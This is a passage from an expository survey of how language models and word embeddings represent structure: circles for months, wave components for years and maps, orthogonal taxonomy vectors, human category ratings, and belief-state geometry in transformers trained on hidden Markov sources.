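Historical years don't wrap round, so the table for them is not circulant, even if its entries depend only on the number of years between two dates. Karkada and colleagues show that with exponential fading the components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers and they no longer come in equal pairs. If the first year is at $x = -1$ and the last at $x = 1$, the components alternate between sines and cosines, each cosine having its average subtracted. The ends of the timeline fix the frequencies:

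$$\tan k = -\sigma k \ \text{ (sines)}, \qquad \tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2} \ \text{ (cosines)}$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the first three values of $k$ are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, and the formula $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$ gives squared amplitudes in the ratio 1 : 0.43 : 0.20.

The first component rises through most of the timeline. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so a plot of one against the other is an arch. The third and later components add faster oscillations, which appear as ripples in three-dimensional plots. Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of articles about the wars, which makes those years different from others and so weakly breaks the symmetry.

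These waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate even when no single component is proportional to it. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. When it has to map evenly spaced points on a circle onto a line from −1 to 1, the first frequency alone leaves 39% of the squared error, five frequencies leave 11% and ten leave 6%. In one dimension, doubling the number of components therefore roughly halves the error. For a two-dimensional map, Karkada and colleagues prove an error bound that falls only as the inverse square root of the number of components, so halving the bound takes about four times as many.

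This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's earlier finding that their probes needed far fewer of the leading principal components to get the order roughly right than to predict accurate values.

Using too many components can also make probes less accurate on years they weren't trained on. Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the others. When the number of components reached 60, the probes fitted the training years perfectly, but the error on the test years rose sharply. Penalising large probe weights removed this peak in error.

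### How much of the map is the country

Places are unevenly spaced, so the formulas don't apply directly. Karkada and colleagues instead built a table for the 48 contiguous US states whose entries depend only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B all had components that looked similar, although Gemma's first component, which the researchers left out, separated two-token names such as "New York" from the others.

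If maps come from word statistics, simple word embeddings should contain them too. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, representing each name by the average of its word vectors. R² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. These scores are well below Llama-2's but still substantial for vectors that involve no processing of the name in context. Part of the gap arises because an average of word vectors can't show which "Washington" a text means. With vectors that Wikipedia2Vec, another static method, had learned for individual Wikipedia articles, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2 7B reached about 0.90 and 0.82.

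The high scores are also weaker evidence for maps than they seem. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true latitudes was 0.35 for Llama-2 7B and 0.06 for GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. When he left a whole continent out of the fitting, the probe's predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average position, whichever representation he used.

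The wave picture suggests why these maps are coarse. The strongest components vary slowly over the globe, so they separate distant regions well, while a town's position within France depends on components that vary quickly and have small amplitudes. Llama-2 does have some finer geography, since its median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors, but R² on a world map is a poor measure of this finer detail.

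Gurnee and Tegmark also found some evidence that the model uses its timeline. The activation of a single neuron in Llama-2 7B tracks release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. So the neuron can affect predicted dates, but three examples are not enough to show that the model uses the whole timeline to predict them.

### Removing the months from each other's company

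The derivation of the circle starts from how often the months appear with one another, but the months still form a circle in the correct order when those co-occurrences are deleted. Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance rate, which makes all 144 month-month entries of $M^\star$ zero, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. The Gram matrix of the resulting month embeddings closely matched the original month-month entries.

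The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more with "August". Deleting 12 entries from the row for "January" leaves 24,988 others, which still shape its embedding. To check this explanation, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from a small table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again setting the month-month entries to zero. The circle reappeared, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

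The researchers picked seasonal words as helper words by their similarity to the month embeddings, so the choice was not entirely independent of the result. However, adding more random words from the vocabulary also reduced the reconstruction error, though more slowly.

Their mathematical argument treats the time of year as a hidden variable. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ in which it is most common, so that its probability at time $t$ is

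$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left(1 + g(t - t_i)\right)$$

where $g$ peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year makes their co-occurrence depend only on $t_i - t_j$. The table for all $N$ seasonal words is then circulant, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, as do the gaps between different pairs. The deletion changes only a 12-by-12 block whose entries never exceed 2 in size, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than $12 \times 2 = 24$, however large $N$ is. With enough seasonal words, the circle therefore survives for the same reason that analogies survive the deletion of their word pairs.

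The limited number of dimensions is part of the explanation. Embeddings that have to compress the table keep the patterns that many words share and fill in the block of zeros to match those patterns. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a related effect in a network trained to compress and rebuild lists of words. As the compressed layer grew, the months lost their ordered arrangement and became nearly orthogonal.

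### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings. They also assume that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They use a weaker assumption in an appendix. The simple version typically gets the frequencies and relative sizes of the components right, but their overall scale wrong.

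For language models, the evidence is that the representations have the predicted shapes. In Gemma 2 2B, the months lie near a circle and the years near a rippled curve. Because Gemma receives each digit as a separate token, 1735, 1835 and 1935 also have unusually similar representations. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) predicts a circulant Gram matrix for the output vectors of the seven weekdays too, because each day has a successor and Sunday leads back to Monday.

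Because "May" is also a common verb, its word embedding lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues excluded it when computing the principal components. In Gemma, the token "May" on its own stays off the circle through all the layers, but after the words "The month of the year is", its representation moves towards the circle from layer to layer. The theory does not explain this correction, because it is based on pairs of words. Karkada and colleagues also did not repeat their deletion experiment on the training text of a language model, so it is only a plausible inference that the circle in Gemma has the same origin as the one in word embeddings.

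The symmetry is also only approximate. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that the summer months lie closer together than the winter months in a language model's representations, though the paper's plots use a nonlinear projection that may alter the spacing.

### Measuring distance along the curve

If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance from January is 0.52 to February and 2 to July. July is six times as far from January as February is, both in the calendar and along the circle, but less than four times as far in a straight line.

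Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when this holds for other curves. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as days of the year, and make two assumptions. The values must correspond one-to-one and continuously to unit vectors in the model. For nearby values, the cosine similarity must be a smooth decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance, with $g'(0) < 0$. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for a short step it is

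$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Every short step in the model is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the theorem that the length of any path along the curve equals the length of the corresponding path in the concept times this constant. The result requires similarity to track distance only between nearby values.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each representation to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through the links. For the dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, route length and calendar distance had a correlation of 0.97. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order was almost perfect, but recent years lay further apart. Replacing each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this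 scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The fit is impressive, but they chose the logarithmic scale after the simpler one had failed. The logarithmic scale also conflicts with the assumption that similarity depends only on the number of years between two dates.

The two theories are also in tension if similarity fades exactly exponentially. The squared distance between neighbours is then proportional to $d$ rather than $d^2$, so measuring the path in ever smaller steps makes it longer without limit, as with a jagged coastline, and the theorem fails. Keeping only the slow waves smooths the curve and makes the theorem hold again. This may be one reason why Modell and colleagues usually had to project representations onto a few dimensions before distances matched, although their own explanation is that real similarity of meaning is richer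 than a simple scale.

Even when a smooth curve fits the points, the positions between them may also mean nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, where a position between Tuesday and Wednesday could stand for late Tuesday. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's representation towards its neighbour by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the representation along the circle had almost no effect on the model's prediction of a train's departure hour, but an equally large move off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. When the researchers moved the representation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the model's output changed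 little near each day and quickly in between, as if the circle were seven separate states in calendar order.

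## Kinds of things: taxonomies and human categories

A taxonomy relates items by inclusion, rather than by position on a scale as a calendar or map does. Every owl is a bird, and every bird is an animal. Researchers usually take the taxonomy from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific meanings, and compare it with a model's vectors for the same words. The vectors for all the words under a general concept such as "animal" share a component for that concept, though researchers disagree about why.

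### Changing one concept without changing another

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from what a concept's vector ought to do. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the context vector makes a model more likely to name an animal. If $v$ represents "animal" and nothing narrower, adding it should not favour "dog" over "eagle". Scores are inner products, so adding $v$ changes the logarithm of the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by

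$$v \cdot (u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{eagle}})$$

This has to be zero, so every animal word must have the same inner product with $v$. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have an inner product of zero with it. Park and colleagues then fix the length of the vector, which they write as $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, so that its inner product with each animal word equals its own squared length. From these definitions they prove that

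$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0, \qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}) = 0$$

The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. For example, "animal" could be $(1, 0, 0)$, "bird" $(1, 1, 0)$ and "mammal" $(1, 0, 1)$. Moving from "mammal" to "bird" adds $(0, 1, -1)$, which changes the kind of animal and leaves the animal component unchanged. The cosine between "bird" and "mammal" is 0.5 because they share that component.

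Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the inner product, and Park and colleagues choose one by whitening the output vectors. They subtract the average output vector, rescale the space so that the vocabulary spreads out equally in every direction, and adjust the context vectors to compensate.

They tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, using the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words, then projected the remaining words and random words onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. For the nouns, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also averaged about 0.

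They also calculated how the odds between pairs of words change when the vector for a broad contrast is added to the context vector. The table gives the average change in log odds and its standard deviation across word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Narrower contrast | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
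| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the standard deviations in the last column are large. A change of 1.22 multiplies the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by 3.4, so the narrower contrast stays fixed only on average. The changes are inner products between fixed vectors, so they would be the same for any input text. They describe the geometry of the output vectors but do not show whether Gemma's layers ever add such a vector.

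### Orthogonality without meaning

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. If "dog", "sandwich" and "running" have unit vectors at right angles to one another, and a concept made up of these three words has their average, $m$, as its vector, then the inner product of $m$ with itself is 1/3, and so is its inner product with "dog". Therefore $m \cdot (\text{dog} - m) = 0$, and even this nonsense category satisfies the theorem exactly.

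Real word vectors come close to this case. Whitening pushes them towards right angles with each other, and in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. The post reports much the same pictures for nonsense categories, and even for untrained output vectors. It also reports that "joy" looked orthogonal to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

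Park replied on the same forum that a plot of this kind contained no estimated vector for "joy". With that vector included, the cosine between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and the difference of the two was 0.68, so those vectors were far from orthogonal. Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several to the paper.

One new baseline replaces each concept's parent with a random concept, and the orthogonality disappears. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if two concept vectors $w$ and $p$ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between $w - p$ and $p$ is always −0.71. The baseline shows that a child's vector contains its parent's, but this is also true of the nonsense category above.

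Another baseline addresses the nonsense categories directly. In the example, the result depends on "dog" contributing to both averages, so Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, leaving some words in the child's sample missing from the parent's. If all word vectors were orthogonal and a child had half as many words as its parent, the cosine would be about −0.24 instead of 0. With shuffled vectors, the measured cosines moved to around −0.2, but with Gemma's real vectors they stayed near zero, because an animal word missing from the parent's sample still resembles the animal words in it. This is reasonable evidence that Gemma's output vectors contain the taxonomy, although the pictures of right angles alone were not.

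### The same pattern from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the geometry without asking what a concept vector is for. They assume that two words appear together less often the further apart they are in the taxonomy, counting the steps up and down the tree. The entries of the co-occurrence matrix $M^\star$ then depend only on that distance $d$. On Wikipedia the average entry falls roughly exponentially, and their fitted curve is

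$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$$

Their example tree has seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The last column below gives each value of $f$ as a rate of co-occurrence.

| Distance | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
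| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

These are values from a curve fitted across WordNet, so the actual rate for "bird" and "fish" may differ.

The eigenvectors of the seven-word table follow from its symmetry. Suppose a list gives "flower" the value 1, "tree" the value −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying the row for "bird" by this list gives $f(4) - f(4) = 0$. The rows for "plant", "animal", "organism" and "fish" also give zero, because each of these words is equally far from "flower" and "tree". The row for "flower" gives $f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$, and the row for "tree" gives −1.80, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The matching list for "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue.

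For the split between plants and animals, give "plant" the value $p$, "flower" and "tree" the value $q$, the three animal words the opposite values, and "organism" 0. The rows for "plant" and "flower" then require

$$\lambda p = [f(0) - f(2)]\,p + 2[f(1) - f(3)]\,q = 1.80p + 1.05q$$

$$\lambda q = [f(1) - f(3)]\,p + [f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4)]\,q = 0.52p + 2.11q$$

The larger solution is $\lambda = 2.71$, with $p$ about 1.15 times $q$. This eigenvalue is higher because "plant", "flower" and "tree" reinforce one another, as do the three animal words, while each lower split involves only two words.

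The seven eigenvalues are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The largest belongs to a component that is positive for every word and varies only with depth in the tree, so it doesn't distinguish the branches. A two-dimensional embedding would keep this component and the split between plants and animals, but lose the difference between "bird" and "fish". Broad distinctions also appear earlier in training. With the word2vec formula and starting value used for "king" and "queen", the plant–animal split reaches its halfway point at time 3.8 and the lower splits at 5.4.

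Nava and Wyart prove that broader splits come before narrower ones in any full binary tree where $f$ is positive and decreasing. This order reflects the total variation across all the words, not the gap between any two. For example, "bird" and "tree" are 1.28 apart along the first split, while "bird" and "fish" are 1.90 apart along the narrower split that separates them. The order is also less secure further down the list, where the component with eigenvalue 1.73 again describes depth and small irregularities in real text could mix it with the two splits at 1.80.

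### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory beyond one tree, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet in which each word above the bottom level has exactly two children. They used 21 root words, with up to 5,000 trees for each, and left out words with several competing meanings. They then compared the predicted Gram matrix with two measured ones, one from word2vec-style embeddings computed directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ for Wikipedia and the other from Gemma 2B's whitened output vectors.

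Their measure compares the spaces spanned by the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the predicted and measured matrices. It equals 1 if the spaces coincide and averages $k/15$ for random ones. Comparing single eigenvectors would be misleading, since splits with equal eigenvalues, such as flower–tree and bird–fish, can mix in any proportion. Subtracting $k/15$ from the measure at each $k$ and summing the results gives a score of 0 for chance and 7 for a perfect match.

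Both sets of vectors scored consistently above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all the words, and they also scored above a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. The Gemma result is more independent than the word2vec-style result, because $M^\star$ supplied both the fitted curve and the word2vec-style embeddings. The scores show that the leading components contain the taxonomy, but not that Gemma uses those components.

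The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, although still above the baselines. This may understate what those layers contain, because Nava and Wyart gave the models each word on its own and didn't search for the best layer or prompt. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers directly in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They wanted to include cases such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player", which the method of Park and colleagues can't handle because it requires single-token words. According to Nava and Wyart, Sakata and colleagues show that a linear transformation can predict the representation of a broader concept from that of a narrower one.

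Nava and Wyart also applied the orthogonality test to embeddings built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. Using separate 70% samples, they again found that the difference between child and parent was nearly orthogonal to the parent. The seven-word tree gives a similar result. If the vector for the concept "plant" is the average of the vectors for "plant", "flower" and "tree", its cosine with the "flower" vector minus that average is −0.04. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce the pattern in Gemma's output vectors, so the pattern is not evidence that training gave Gemma a special mechanism for hierarchies.

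The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Park and colleagues say they are describing the structure that linear representations have if they exist, not explaining why they exist. The predictions differ slightly in that Park and colleagues expect exact right angles in the ideal case, while the co-occurrence model predicts small deviations from them even without noise. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that usefulness does not drive the organisation. That is harder to establish for a language model, which has to group animal words to predict them. Nobody in these studies retrained a language model on text where words that are close in the taxonomy no longer appear together.

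### Human categories

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. WordNet doesn't record this difference and counts both equally as birds. Both theories, in their ideal form, also leave out typicality. In Park and colleagues' theory, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and in the co-occurrence model all the words directly under "bird" are equally similar to it. If a model does represent typicality, it must do so in the deviations that both theories treat as noise.

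In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models' embeddings with data from classic psychology experiments on categories. Groups of nearby embeddings matched people's categories well above chance, but the embeddings agreed only weakly with people's ratings of typicality. A grouping score tests only the boundaries of a category, because it depends on whether "robin" and "penguin" are grouped together and not on which is nearer the centre. Measuring typicality requires finer distances, and the result depends on what researchers take as the centre. The embedding of the word "bird", for example, reflects all the ways people use the word, so it may not lie near the embeddings of the most typical birds.

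Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared answers instead of internal vectors. They asked language models, and multimodal models that also accept images, to pick the odd one out of three objects. They used the answers to fit a vector for each object, and these vectors grouped the objects much as people do. A single answer shows only which pair is the most similar. With "bird", "fish" and "tree", any decreasing $f$ makes "tree" the odd one out, so recovering finer distances takes many answers. The fitted vectors summarise the model's behaviour, and the model may not contain the same vectors internally.

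Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, connect internal vectors with human ratings and model behaviour. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the US rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale. For 32 of these scales, they computed a direction in each of two Llama models by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". The words' positions along each direction correlated with the human ratings, from just over 0.3 on the weakest scale to over 0.8 on the strongest. The model with 3 billion parameters matched the ratings slightly better than the one with 70 billion.

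The directions also relate to one another much as human ratings do. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the directions for beauty and softness usually have a positive cosine. Three principal components explain over 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions were orthogonal. In both the models and the survey, the first component corresponds closely to good versus bad. The second and third components match less well individually, but the three together span a similar space.

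To test whether these angles affect the output, Kozlowski and Boutyline added the direction for one scale to a word's representation and asked the model to rate the word on another. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects followed the cosine between the two directions. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the larger model. This is more direct evidence of use than the taxonomy studies provide, because the change could affect the answer only through the remaining layers.

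These side effects do not necessarily conflict with the requirement that changing one concept should leave others alone. Park and colleagues work with whitened vectors at the output, while Kozlowski and Boutyline use ordinary cosines in earlier layers, so directions that overlap in one setting may be orthogonal in the other. The overlap is still a practical problem for anyone trying to adjust a model's behaviour in those earlier layers.

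A single vector for each word also leaves out context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the representations of about 1,000 words move when a neutral prompt is replaced by one about, for example, the word's category or sensory properties. No common direction described the movement, since the first principal component accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance, depending on the model and layer. Words for concrete things moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in the four models for which they report details.

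Hu and colleagues find that the arrangement of concepts in context is similar across models, and they also argue that it cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics. This need not contradict Nava and Wyart, whose clearest results concern output vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of the text.

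## Contexts that predict the same continuation

A language model needs vectors for whole contexts as well as for single words. Contexts with different wording, such as the two earlier sentences about the capital of France, can have the same likely continuation. For a few simple sources of data, researchers can calculate exactly which contexts an ideal predictor could treat alike and compare the result with the vectors inside trained transformers.

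### What an ideal predictor can discard

Suppose that a coin has an unknown bias and that every bias is equally likely beforehand. After ten flips with seven heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 67%, whatever order the heads came in. An ideal predictor can therefore replace the series with two counts. Statisticians call a summary of this kind a predictive sufficient statistic. A summary $s$ of the tokens so far has this property if

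$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_1, \dots, x_n))$$

The order of the tokens matters if the source changes over time. A hidden Markov model is a source with a hidden state that changes at random and affects which tokens it emits. For example, one such source might have two states, A and B, and stay in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. Someone who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each state, which researchers call a belief. Let $b$ be the probability that the source will be in state A when it emits the next token, starting at 0.5.

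If the first token is 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.8$ that the state was A. The source may then switch, so $b = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the second token is 0, the probability that the state was A falls to $0.74 \times 0.2 / (0.74 \times 0.2 + 0.26 \times 0.8) = 0.416$, and allowing for another possible switch gives $b = 0.43$.

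The belief fixes the probability that the next token is 1, which is $0.8b + 0.2(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.6b$.

| Context | Belief that the next state is A | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 64% |
| 1 0 | 0.433 | 46% |
| 1 1 0 | 0.547 | 53% |
| 0 1 1 | 0.772 | 66% |
| 1 1 1 | 0.862 | 72% |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.865 | 72% |

The contexts "1 1 0" and "0 1 1" contain the same tokens but lead to different predictions, because recent tokens are better evidence about the current state. The last two contexts differ in length and in their first token, yet an ideal predictor could give them almost the same vector.

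A model can discard the differences between contexts that predict the same continuation, but it doesn't have to. The complete text is also a sufficient statistic, so a model that kept every token could predict just as well.

### Probing for the summary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, tested what information trained models keep in their representations. They trained small transformers on artificial data for which they could calculate a sufficient statistic, then fitted probes to the representation at the last token of each sequence.

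In one setting, each sequence consisted of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean and spread. The probes recovered both the mean and the spread of the numbers so far, even for sequences centred near 5 when the training sequences were centred near 1. From the representation at the tenth number, they recovered that number almost perfectly but the first nine only roughly, so the transformer had not simply stored the list. The best guess at the next number requires only the mean, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the model kept more information than its training objective required.

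In another setting, the tokens were random points inside one of 784 possible rectangles. The ideal summary is the smallest box that contains all the points, together with the number of points. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time on an evenly spaced grid and 88.5% on an uneven one.

The third setting was a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 tokens. Probes recovered the belief about the next state with 90.8% accuracy, but the next state on the most likely path with only 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer specifically represents the sufficient statistic. But the most likely path depends on the whole sequence, including tokens that the transformer had not yet received. When the representation included the token emitted in the next state, accuracy for the path rose to 80.8%. A gap remains, but accuracy also varied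 by several points between training runs.

Because this source has four states and 64 tokens, the next-token probabilities almost always determine the belief, so any model that predicts well contains the belief in some form.

The published version extends the approach to real text using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that describes each document as a mixture of topics. Zhang and colleagues found that large language models encode these mixtures, although a document's topics provide only a small part of the information needed to predict real text.

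### Differences that matter only later

To separate beliefs from next-token predictions, researchers need a source in which different beliefs give the same prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "0 1" can tell that the random bit comes next. After "1 0", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next token has a 50% chance of being 1. But if it is 0, the token after it must be 0 in the first case ("0 1 0") and 1 in the second ("1 0 0").

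A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a single memory, so it has to keep these contexts distinct in that memory to make the later prediction. A transformer can instead use attention to look back at the original tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem for recurrent networks does not directly apply to transformers, so whether transformers keep the distinction has to be tested experimentally.

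Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. An ideal predictor of this source moves among 36 beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers used linear regression to map the transformer's residual stream to these beliefs. Distances between the resulting points matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. Fitting the regression to the beliefs favours the first figure, but the result still shows that the transformer retained distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token. The full arrangement appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers.

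Their best-known picture comes from another source, Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, whose corners represent certainty about one state. The general rule for updating a belief $\eta$ (a row of probabilities) after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries. Repeating these updates folds the triangle into itself again and again, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream that reproduced this fractal in detail. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

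The match is striking, but results on Mess3 can't show that a model tracks anything beyond the next token, because in Mess3 the beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. A model can also solve a task without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that does this on the three-bit task with perfect accuracy.

### Several hidden processes at once

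Two independent copies of the two-state source have four joint states, so a belief about the joint state takes three numbers. Because the copies don't affect each other, one number per copy is enough. For $N$ copies, separate beliefs take $N$ numbers instead of the $2^N - 1$ needed for a joint belief.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers represent a joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes at once, each with a two-dimensional belief, and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had five parts. The joint belief has 242 dimensions, while the separate beliefs have ten in total. After training, 11 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, close to the ten for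 separate beliefs and far below the 135 for the joint belief. The five beliefs occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, and the separation had already begun in the token embeddings.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. An observer can't tell which tokens are false, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their representations to about ten dimensions early in training. At higher noise levels, the representations later expanded into more dimensions, which improved the transformers' predictions. This suggests that training favours separate representations even when an ideal predictor would not use them.

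### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Those transformers learned only from artificial data. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Each prompt was a long list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, although the prompt never stated its mean or spread.

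With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the representations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve in order of the mean. Changing the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 500 produced a second curve, orthogonal to the first. Linear probes could identify the mean with 99% accuracy in the last layer. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means, so no single direction represents the mean across the whole range.

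Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

To change the belief directly, they moved last-layer representations for a mean of 300 halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. The predictions then had a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread much closer to 100. Following a second curve, derived from the probes' weights, also worked better than a straight line, but only between about 300 and 500.

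In an ideal model, the straight line would work. Scores are inner products, so if we ignore the normalisation step before the output, the halfway vector gives each number $x$ the average of its two original scores. For exact bell curves with equal spread, the scores depend on $(x-300)^2$ and $(x-700)^2$, whose average is

$$\frac{(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2}{2} = (x-500)^2 + 200^2$$

The constant $200^2$ doesn't affect the probabilities, so the result would be exactly a bell curve with mean 500 and the original spread. The failure in Llama must come from the normalisation or from scores that don't follow the bell curve. The scores of numbers far from the mean are probably inaccurate, because such numbers rarely occur and errors there add little to the training loss.

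The researchers made these changes in the last layer, so only the final conversion to probabilities came after them. The experiment therefore shows which vectors produce which predictions, but not whether earlier layers compute with the curve.

### Does the model use the belief?

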